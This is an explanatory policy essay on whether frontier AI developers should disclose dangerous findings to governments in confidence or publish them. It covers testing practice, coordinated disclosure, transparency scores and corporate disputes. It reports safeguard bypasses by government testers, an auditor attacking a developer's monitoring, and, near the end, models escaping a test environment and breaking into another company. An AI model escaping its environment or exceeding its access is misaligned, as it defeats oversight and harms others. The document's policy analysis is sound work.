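# Confidential Disclosure to Governments versus Public Disclosure by AI Developers

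## What AI developers know and whom they can tell

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It tests a model before releasing it, and its staff often work with the model well before customers can. It learns things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what the model can do with its safety features off, how those features fail, and what has already gone wrong. The developer publishes some of this information in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. It shares some with governments or auditors and keeps the rest inside the company.

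Public disclosure means publishing information for anyone to read and use. Confidential disclosure means giving it to a government body or an auditor on terms that bar or limit publication. Which one makes sense depends a good deal on the information and on what the recipient can do with it.

### Five kinds of information

Capability test results record what a model can do, such as whether it can plan an attack on a computer network or help a novice with dangerous biology. A developer can disclose the score separately from the prompts, tools and worked attempts behind it. The score alone is useful to a general reader, but anyone who wants to check or repeat the result also needs the supporting material.

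A developer also knows where its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a model and to stop the model from acting against its instructions, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and replies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the training that shapes a model's general behaviour, which a company can usually describe without revealing a specific weakness, and safeguards such as classifiers and internal monitoring, whose details could help an attacker get around them.

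That paper is mainly about the internal use of unreleased models. Developers use these models to do AI research, generate training data and evaluate other models. Outsiders see little of this because there is no product for them to examine. Charnock and colleagues want companies to say how long the models run without a human steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some information of this kind is already public. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview in the later stages of that model's own development.

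Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Some laws classify the most serious as critical safety incidents and require developers to report them. Near-misses and odd behaviour are less serious but more common. An industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treats these as better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports.

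The remaining kind of information is security arrangements and trade secrets. A company knows how it guards its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It also knows its training methods and how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosing this division could expose research strategy, and that a visible shift towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own.

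### The recipients and what each can do

Published information is available to everyone at once, including security staff, academics, customers, legislators and criminals. Readers can check a claim, prepare for a danger or press for a law, but the developer cannot take the information back.

A safety institute is a government body that studies and tests models. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that exists to inform governments. It can test a model, advise the company, brief ministers and publish. However, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill seemed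 in doubt in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test. About two weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House was dropping a block on British testing of advanced American models.

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had also stopped publishing its research. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft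 and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST.

A regulator can demand documents, investigate and penalise within the limits of the statute that empowers it. The AI Office, a body of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53.

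Intelligence and security agencies know from classified sources who is attacking whom, so they can judge whether a new ability matters to a real adversary. They can warn a bank or a power company without a public announcement. Some of them also break into networks as part of their work, and may want the ability for their own use. In practice, their work overlaps with that of the safety institutes. AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, when designing its hacking tests. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part.

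An auditor is an outside organisation that a developer gives access to on agreed terms. It has no legal authority over the company, but it can credibly dispute the company's account in public if the terms allow. David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues use this example to show what outside scrutiny can add.

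Rival firms are the only recipients that can fix the same flaw in their own models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its safeguards or tests.

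Any private channel also needs protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal for this kind of reporting, warns that malicious actors could intercept what developers send, so it asks developers to apply their internal security standards to outside disclosures too.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Both private briefings to officials and public disclosures can be voluntary or required by law. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which follows a specific event and normally runs only from company to authority. It warns that companies will say less in a voluntary forum if speaking there exposes them to reporting duties. The warning is plausible, though it comes from the companies that would have to report.

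Before releasing a model, a developer can still change or delay it in response to a finding. After release, a finding can help users and defenders, but other people already have the model. A company may also use a model for important internal work when it has no release date. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

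A developer can also choose between giving a written briefing and giving direct access to the model. A briefing is the developer's own account, while access lets the recipient run its own tests. Access ranges from sending the model questions and reading its answers to inspecting its weights and inner workings. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks in a report that nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because reports leave a written record that regulators can hold against the company later. Regulators can do that only if someone eventually gets the means to check the record against the facts.

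Existing arrangements combine these choices in different ways. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, cover models before and after release, and give access to the model itself. SB 53 requires written quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, even before a model is released. The rules of a scheme can also be confidential. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month.

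### How a pre-deployment test runs

In pre-deployment testing, a government body or outside evaluator tests a model before its release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes its process at the time. The company and the institute first agree on access. The testers want the version that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also want to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. AISI assigns one code name to the company and another to the exercise, and restricts the details to staff on a named list. Because the time before a release is short, the testers design their experiments and draft the report before the model arrives. They discuss the safeguards and the company's own results with its engineers, and may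 seek a guarantee that the company will not log their test questions. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and write-up. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of attacks by experts and studies of how much the model helps people with a task. AISI then reports its findings to the company, which decides what to change before release.

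The findings are advisory, and AISI wrote at the time that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Developers do make repairs in response. AISI has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The testers found ways to bypass those safeguards, and the companies then worked to fix the weaknesses. In another case, CyberScoop reported that work with NIST had uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. Governments can also have difficulty sharing information with developers. AISI said in its early account that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

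### One finding, five routes

Suppose that on 1 March a developer finds that its unreleased model, with safeguards off, can break into well-defended company networks without human help. It plans to release the model on 1 May. The example is invented, but it resembles a published result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a practice network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

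If the developer publishes in the first week of March, everyone learns of the result at the same time. Network operators have nearly two months to patch their systems and tighten access before the model is on sale. Independent experts can question the result, and legislators can ask what the company plans to do. Competitors learn that the feat is possible. Criminals and hostile states learn this too, and also that the model is worth stealing. Attackers gain more if the company publishes its method as well as the result. After the real finding, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, alerted defenders with a public warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

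If the developer tells AISI instead, a small group of officials learns in March. With access, they can repeat the test and tell the developer which safeguards fail, probably before 1 May. They can alert the NCSC, which can privately warn the operators of vital services. They can also write to the prime minister, as AISI did on 29 November 2026. Its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was public a day later. But the officials cannot stop the release, and an ordinary company with a vulnerable network hears nothing unless AISI or the developer decides to speak. AISI can publish quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

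The legal duty to report determines when a regulator learns of the finding. A break-in on a practice network has no victim and no stolen model, so a rule about incidents may not cover it. The finding might instead go into a quarterly summary of risk from internal use. If the last summary was submitted at the end of February, the next is due at the end of May, four weeks after the release. A regulator that hears in time can ask whether the company is following its frontier AI framework, the published account of how it manages catastrophic risk, and can use whatever powers its statute provides, but this doesn't help network operators until somebody warns them.

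An auditor who reads a company's internal evidence, questions its staff and perhaps tests the model might find that the safeguards are weaker than the company believes. Only the company can then act on that finding, unless the audit agreement allows the auditor to publish it or report it to a government. Customers who later read that an auditor has reviewed the model may learn little about what the review found.

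If the developer keeps the finding to itself, it can still strengthen the safeguards, guard the weights more closely or postpone the release, and a careful company might do all three. Outsiders find out on 1 May at the earliest, unless an employee leaks the finding or someone steals it, and network operators lose two months they could have used to prepare. Meanwhile, the company may be using the model internally, where no outsider can judge its precautions.

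A developer can combine these routes, for example by telling AISI in March and publishing in May. People disagree over which should be the default. Some argue that developers should tell governments in confidence, because officials can then act on dangerous details without revealing them to attackers, and because companies will admit more in private. Others argue that developers should publish, because outsiders can check only what they can see, and because a government that alone knows of a danger may fail to act on it. A third position is layered disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and gives the more detailed or sensitive parts only to chosen recipients.

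## The case for telling governments in confidence

People who favour confidential disclosure want governments, and anyone else who can reduce the danger, to hear about findings first, but they rarely want the findings kept secret permanently. The industry's version of this view comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are the companies that would be disclosing. The view also has supporters who don't sell models. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from government, industry, civil society and universities, and set out the most detailed plan in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. O'Brien is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The plan is meant to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before a finding becomes public.

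### Four arguments for confidentiality

The most familiar argument is about attackers.

1. News that a model has a dangerous ability, or details of how testers brought it out, can help people who would misuse it.
2. Defenders need time to prepare.
3. A private report lets defenders start preparing without alerting attackers.
4. So a developer that finds a dangerous ability should first tell defenders, in private.

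O'Brien and colleagues think countermeasures against a dangerous ability can arrive in time only if hostile people don't know the ability exists or have no access to a model that has it. If nobody outside the company can get at such a model, a test result alone gives attackers little beyond a reason to steal it. Secrecy helps most when attackers have access, or soon will, but don't realise what the model can do. New abilities can go unnoticed for some time, but anyone can test a widely available model, so the secret may not last. The strength of the argument for secrecy depends on how much attackers gain from published results, which is an empirical question.

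Another argument concerns what companies are willing to admit.

1. A developer knows about failures that outsiders cannot discover for themselves.
2. If it expects an admission to reach the press, the courts or its rivals, it will admit less.
3. A confidential channel with legal protection removes much of that fear.
4. So a government will learn more in private than the public would learn from publication.

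The Frontier Model Forum says the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar fears, including that an agency with poor security will leak trade secrets. They also describe legal risks in testing. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime by receiving it, and sometimes the only way to confirm a dangerous ability is to do something illegal, such as making a controlled substance.

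This support is weaker than it looks because the interviewees included company staff. The third premise also depends on who receives the report, since confidentiality hides nothing from a regulator that receives it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies might worry less about reporting to CAISI because its parent institute, NIST, is not a regulator. The long history of bank supervision can help test whether firms are more candid in private.

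The argument from classified knowledge is about what a government can add.

1. How dangerous an ability is depends partly on what hostile states and groups are trying to do, and on where a country's defences are weak.
2. Governments hold some of this knowledge in classified form and cannot share it with the public.
3. Officials who know both the finding and the classified facts can judge the danger better and warn the people at risk.
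4. So developers should tell governments about dangerous findings early and in private.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that governments have classified information about chemical, biological and nuclear threats that companies don't have. They add that a government could use a warning to test whether other models of similar size have the same ability, check whether the electricity grid needs stronger protection, ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully, or alert allies. This is a good argument for telling governments but a weaker one for telling nobody else, because officials can also apply their classified knowledge to a published result. They need a private channel for details too dangerous to publish, and for the conversation that follows, in which they may have to reveal a secret to explain why the finding worries them.

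The last argument is about timing.

1. A finding is most useful while the developer can still change or delay the model.
2. At that stage the finding is often provisional, and publishing it could cause alarm over a mistake or advertise an ability before anyone has defences against it.
3. Waiting until the finding is fit to publish may mean waiting until after release.
4. So the developer should use a private channel, which can carry the finding in time.

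The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a company briefing officials on preliminary results from its own attempts to break a model. Some companies have already used the time before release in a similar way, holding back the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch their systems first, as Gold reported for CNN. The worry about alarm is the weakest part of the argument, since alarmed network operators can start patching immediately. The argument also gives no reason to keep the finding secret after release.

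### How coordinated disclosure would work

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their design from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security. Someone who finds a software flaw privately tells the software's maker or a go-between, so that the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. Their proposal applies this practice to dual-use capabilities, which pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also have defensive uses. Examples are helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

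The process starts with a finder, who may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. Congress would require developers to report, and others could report voluntarily. If a company kept quiet about a finding, its employees could report it through a protected whistleblower channel. A developer's report would list the relevant tests and their results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues also want some way of checking reports, and penalties for missing or inaccurate ones.

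The reports go to a coordinator, preferably a government office, whose staff work out what sort of danger each report concerns and how urgent it is, then pass it on. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a staff of 15 with about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

Each kind of danger would have a lead agency and a working group of "defenders" from other agencies, companies and civil society. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on cyberattacks, and the defence or health department would lead on biological weapons. Some dangers fit no existing agency, such as a model that can copy itself and spread without human help. The coordinator would handle these until it found a more suitable lead. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president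 and the National Security Council.

The defenders would choose a response using a shared scale modelled on one that CISA uses for software flaws, with levels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The level would depend on how much harm the ability could do and how easily someone could exploit it. O'Brien and colleagues admit that the labels leave room for disagreement, since one official's "high" might mean ten expected deaths and another's a thousand, so they want everyone to agree on rough orders of magnitude in advance. The measures would vary with the danger. A developer might restrict access, guard the weights more closely or pause development, and a cloud provider might refuse to run the model.

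In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens its security, then works with federal agencies, using the model to find and patch flaws across several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. That outcome depends on having a year to prepare and on utilities installing the patches. In their biological scenario, O'Brien and colleagues allow only six to twelve months before many others could build a similar tool.

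### What the United States has built since

Some of this now exists. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to work with other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the text in the Federal Register, the AI industry's participation is voluntary. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that AI models have found, validates them, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws need fixing first. It then discloses the flaws through a platform that CISA already used for this purpose.

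Gold Eagle resembles the coordinator in the 2024 proposal but handles different information. It collects flaws that AI has found in other people's software, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted reports on what the models themselves can do. Gold Eagle is therefore closer to the older practice they borrowed from. The difference affects how long the information has to stay secret. A flaw can safely be published once users have patched it, but a model that found one flaw can go on to find others, so there is no similar point at which its abilities become safe to disclose.

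Gold Eagle also has limited power. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, not a means of ordering companies to fix flaws. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help deciding what to patch first.

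The same order also requires officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a classified threshold and so count as covered frontier models. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is also voluntary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory.

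O'Brien's institute welcomed the order and listed its gaps in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, in which Rosen and O'Brien collected their own and their colleagues' comments. The order covers hacking but not biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, or the automation of AI research. It also appears to give outside evaluators no role in the classified tests. O'Brien urged the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release.

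### What the companies ask for

The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protection for those who share information, and clearer rules about what they may share. For mandatory incident reporting, it asks for a narrow definition of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave enough time to analyse the event. It says that sharing among its members has led to concrete safety improvements, but doesn't describe any. It also says it is exploring suitable ways to share information with governments.

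The Forum's members would benefit directly from these rules, which would shield what they admit and reduce what they must report. That doesn't make the requests unreasonable. O'Brien and colleagues also want protection from liability, and they would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. But they combine these protections with a duty to report, penalties for inaccurate reports and safeguards for whistleblowers, none of which the Forum recommends.

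American law already offers one version of the protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and offers confidentiality and some protection from antitrust law and regulators. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it as a model for reports on AI. However, a stopgap keeps the liability protection in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing for an extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Even if Congress extends the law, it covers cyber threats, so a company with a worrying result about biological weapons would probably need protection from elsewhere.

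### What the view has to show

All four arguments assume that somebody competent receives the report. O'Brien and colleagues say the coordinator needs technical expertise, good relationships with companies and agencies, independence from any one party and extremely strong security. A government can fall short on any of these. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the White House's task force was struggling with expertise and partnerships by October 2026. CISA, which leads in the 2024 cyber scenario, was absent from the project. O'Brien also warned that government hiring and security clearances move too slowly for a crisis, and suggested a reserve of experts who already hold clearances.

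The recipients must also act on what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a body able to receive reports may not be able to respond to them. If officials receive a warning and do nothing, the public may be worse off than if the company had published it, because some people who would have acted never heard it. Even a good government test achieves little if the developer can ignore the findings, so one of Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues wanted the voluntary framework to set out how companies should respond to findings before they release a model further.

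Finally, the officials must answer to somebody, because secrecy about a finding also conceals what they did with it. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, may want to keep a model's ability secret so that it can use it. Suppose that officials learn in March that a model can break into well-defended networks, and that attackers use it in June to shut down a hospital. Patients could hold the officials responsible only if a court, a legislative committee or an inspector could find out what the officials knew and what they did about it. Rosen makes a related point about the American order, arguing that public confidence will depend on how the government balances security against transparency and oversight by Congress.

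## The case for publishing

Confidential disclosure requires the public to trust both the developer that reports a danger and the officials who hear about it. People who favour publication want outsiders to be able to check both. Most ask for test results, test methods and safety plans, and even the most radical proposal would keep model weights secret.

### What outsiders can do with the information

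A developer can make honest mistakes when it tests its own model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in 2025 that the science of testing AI is too young for outsiders to assume that a company's tests are sound. It cited the research group Epoch AI, which ran an OpenAI model on a mathematics benchmark and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. Outsiders can make such checks only if the company publishes enough detail for them to repeat the test, which a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" does not provide.

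Government testers catch mistakes too, as AISI and CAISI did when they found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. But officials who cannot share what they know have few people to ask for a second opinion. AI 2040, a July 2026 plan to slow AI development through a deal between the United States and China, emphasizes this problem. Under present secrecy, it argues, the only technical experts with the latest information work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate, so they have an obvious conflict of interest.

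Buyers and insurers can also act on published information. A bank that builds a service on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and if it knows about them, it can choose a different model or limit what the service does. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover. This works only if the published material is honest and complete enough to use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), on how public bodies vet AI products, warns that voluntary reports from vendors tend to be selective and cautious, and recommends helping public-sector staff run their own evaluations.

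Voters need the information to judge regulators as well as companies. AI 2040 describes a corrupt regulator that punishes companies it dislikes, and a company that falsely accuses a fair regulator of doing so. If the evidence is secret, the public and the courts cannot tell these cases apart. They also cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning, which matters more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

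Finally, anyone can compare a public promise with what the company does. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects developers to skip fewer tests if they must publicly disclose the ones they skip. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about audits by outside evaluators who work inside a developer. If nobody publishes the review, outsiders cannot judge its quality, and the company faces no public pressure to fix what the evaluators found. The paper concedes that secrecy may make developers more willing to let evaluators in.

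### Total research transparency

AI 2040 takes the argument much further. Its preferred option, "total research transparency", would make nearly all frontier AI research public at once, including algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret.

Companies would train models only in special research datacentres under American and Chinese monitoring. The weights and other secrets would be kept in an internal database that no human could read. Everything else would go into a second internal database, from which anyone could request material. Whatever left the datacentre would also be added to a free public database. To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, the outgoing connection would carry only about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for a share of it. At that speed, sending a one-terabyte file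 would take nearly twelve days, even using the whole connection. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the datacentres to run experiments on unfinished models.

The main reason to publish is to improve decisions by governments and companies, because many independent experts could examine the case for a model's safety. The second is to make abuse of power harder, because a company or government that trained a model to be secretly loyal to it would leave a public trail. Publishing would also weaken the race between companies, since none could keep a new algorithm to itself, and it would let far more safety researchers work on the latest models.

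The plan acknowledges large drawbacks. It estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, compared with 47% if auditors released redacted reports and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed site. Its writers say they are not security experts, and they accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. They also expect opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch, and they fear "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that might embarrass them because they could not hide the results. This is close to the argument that companies are more candid in private, and it is a serious problem because the results of tests for misbehaviour are among those outsiders most need to see.

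The proposal also depends on the deal between the two governments. A company that published its algorithms today would give them to rivals and get nothing in return, so the proposal offers little guidance to a developer acting alone.

### Why companies leave things out

Without a law or treaty, companies choose what to publish. Economists have worked out when that choice reveals the truth. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the basic result to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

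Suppose each firm's model gets a safety score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A firm can publish its true score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. It wants readers to think as well of it as possible, and readers know that it has a score. If every firm stayed silent, readers would assume that each had the average score, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those firms publish, readers know that a silent firm scored below 0.5 and estimate its score at 0.25. Firms above 0.25 then gain by publishing, and this repeats until readers assume that a silent firm has the worst score and every firm above 0 publishes.

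Dye, in 1985, and Jung and Kwon, in 1988, studied what happens when a firm may have no score at all. Let q be the chance that it has none, and suppose that it cannot prove this. Firms with scores below some cut-off, τ, now stay silent. A reader who comes across a silent firm has to consider two possibilities:

- The firm has no score. The chance of this is q, and the reader's best guess is the average, ½.
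- The firm is hiding a score below τ. The chance of this is (1 − q)τ, and the hidden scores average τ/2.

The reader weights the two guesses by their chances, which gives an estimate for a silent firm of

[q × ½ + (1 − q)τ × τ/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)τ]

A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal τ. Multiplying out gives

q(½ − τ) = (1 − q)τ²/2

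or, rearranged, (1 − q)τ² + 2qτ − q = 0. The positive solution is

τ = (√q − q)/(1 − q) = √q/(1 + √q)

If q is 0.25, then τ = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so a one-in-four chance that a firm has no result lets firms hide the worst third of results. Readers estimate every silent firm at 1/3, which is too high for a firm that scored 0.1 and too low for a typical firm that has no result. Even a 1% chance lets firms hide the worst eleventh.

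Costs have a similar effect. Suppose everyone knows the firm has a score, but publishing it costs the firm c, perhaps through lawsuits or help to rivals. At the cut-off, a firm does equally well by publishing, which gets it τ − c, or staying silent, which gets it τ/2, so τ = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst-scoring fifth of firms stay silent.

AI companies have many ways to keep readers unsure whether a bad result exists. They can say that a test is unfinished, that no good test exists, or that a model does not need testing. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

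The hidden share may well be larger than the formula suggests, because real companies have options that the simple model rules out. They can avoid running a test that might go badly or, as *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out, highlight the benchmarks on which they do well. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

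A possible remedy is to require developers to list every test they ran or skipped, and to let somebody check the list. The q in the formula would then fall towards zero, and readers could treat a missing score as bad news even if publishing scores remained voluntary.

### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what companies publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the data and computing power used in training to safety tests and a model's effects after release. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices, gathered the information themselves for six companies, and gave companies a chance to clarify.

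The average score on the Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The Index covered every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft, and all five of those members ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little benefit in a high one.

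The fall occurred partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

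Public scoring worked better in 2024, when companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A company with a low score is not necessarily hiding a danger, since many indicators have little to do with safety. Companies generally publish some results on abilities and risks, but often leave out the methods needed to repeat the tests.

### Google's late safety report

When Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary international commitments, in 2024, it promised to "publicly report" its models' abilities and risks and to explain whether outsiders such as governments had helped to assess them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, a Google manager called the release "experimental", although the company had already offered the model to all its free users. Google published a short report after 22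 days and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In an open letter that August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its promises. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argued that the late report violated the spirit of one commitment and that Google explicitly broke another by not saying whether governments had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". It also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

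The complaint about timing is open to dispute, because the promise to report publicly set no deadline. The complaint about government testing was stronger, and the pressure brought out the useful fact that AISI had tested the model only after release. Anyone who heard about the testing would probably have assumed it came before release. AISI must have known otherwise, but the public found out only five months later.

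The legislators also wanted a fixed timetable for future reports, and a later case suggests that the problem continued. Gallagher gives the account of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to the older model's evaluations, and later said it had also run further tests, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think users had been running 3.1 Pro since the update.

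### OpenAI's disputed promise

In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. On the watchdog's reading, that rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had not put them in place. If so, OpenAI may also have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

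OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that this model could, but it admitted it had no robust test of the ability and had relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

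The critics could make their case only because OpenAI had published the framework, the risk rating and the admission about its tests. But publication didn't settle the argument, because the answer depended partly on an ability that OpenAI could not measure reliably.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible could clearly work independently for long periods and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the framework's highest danger level, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may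 have broken the law, citing "facts already in the public record" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

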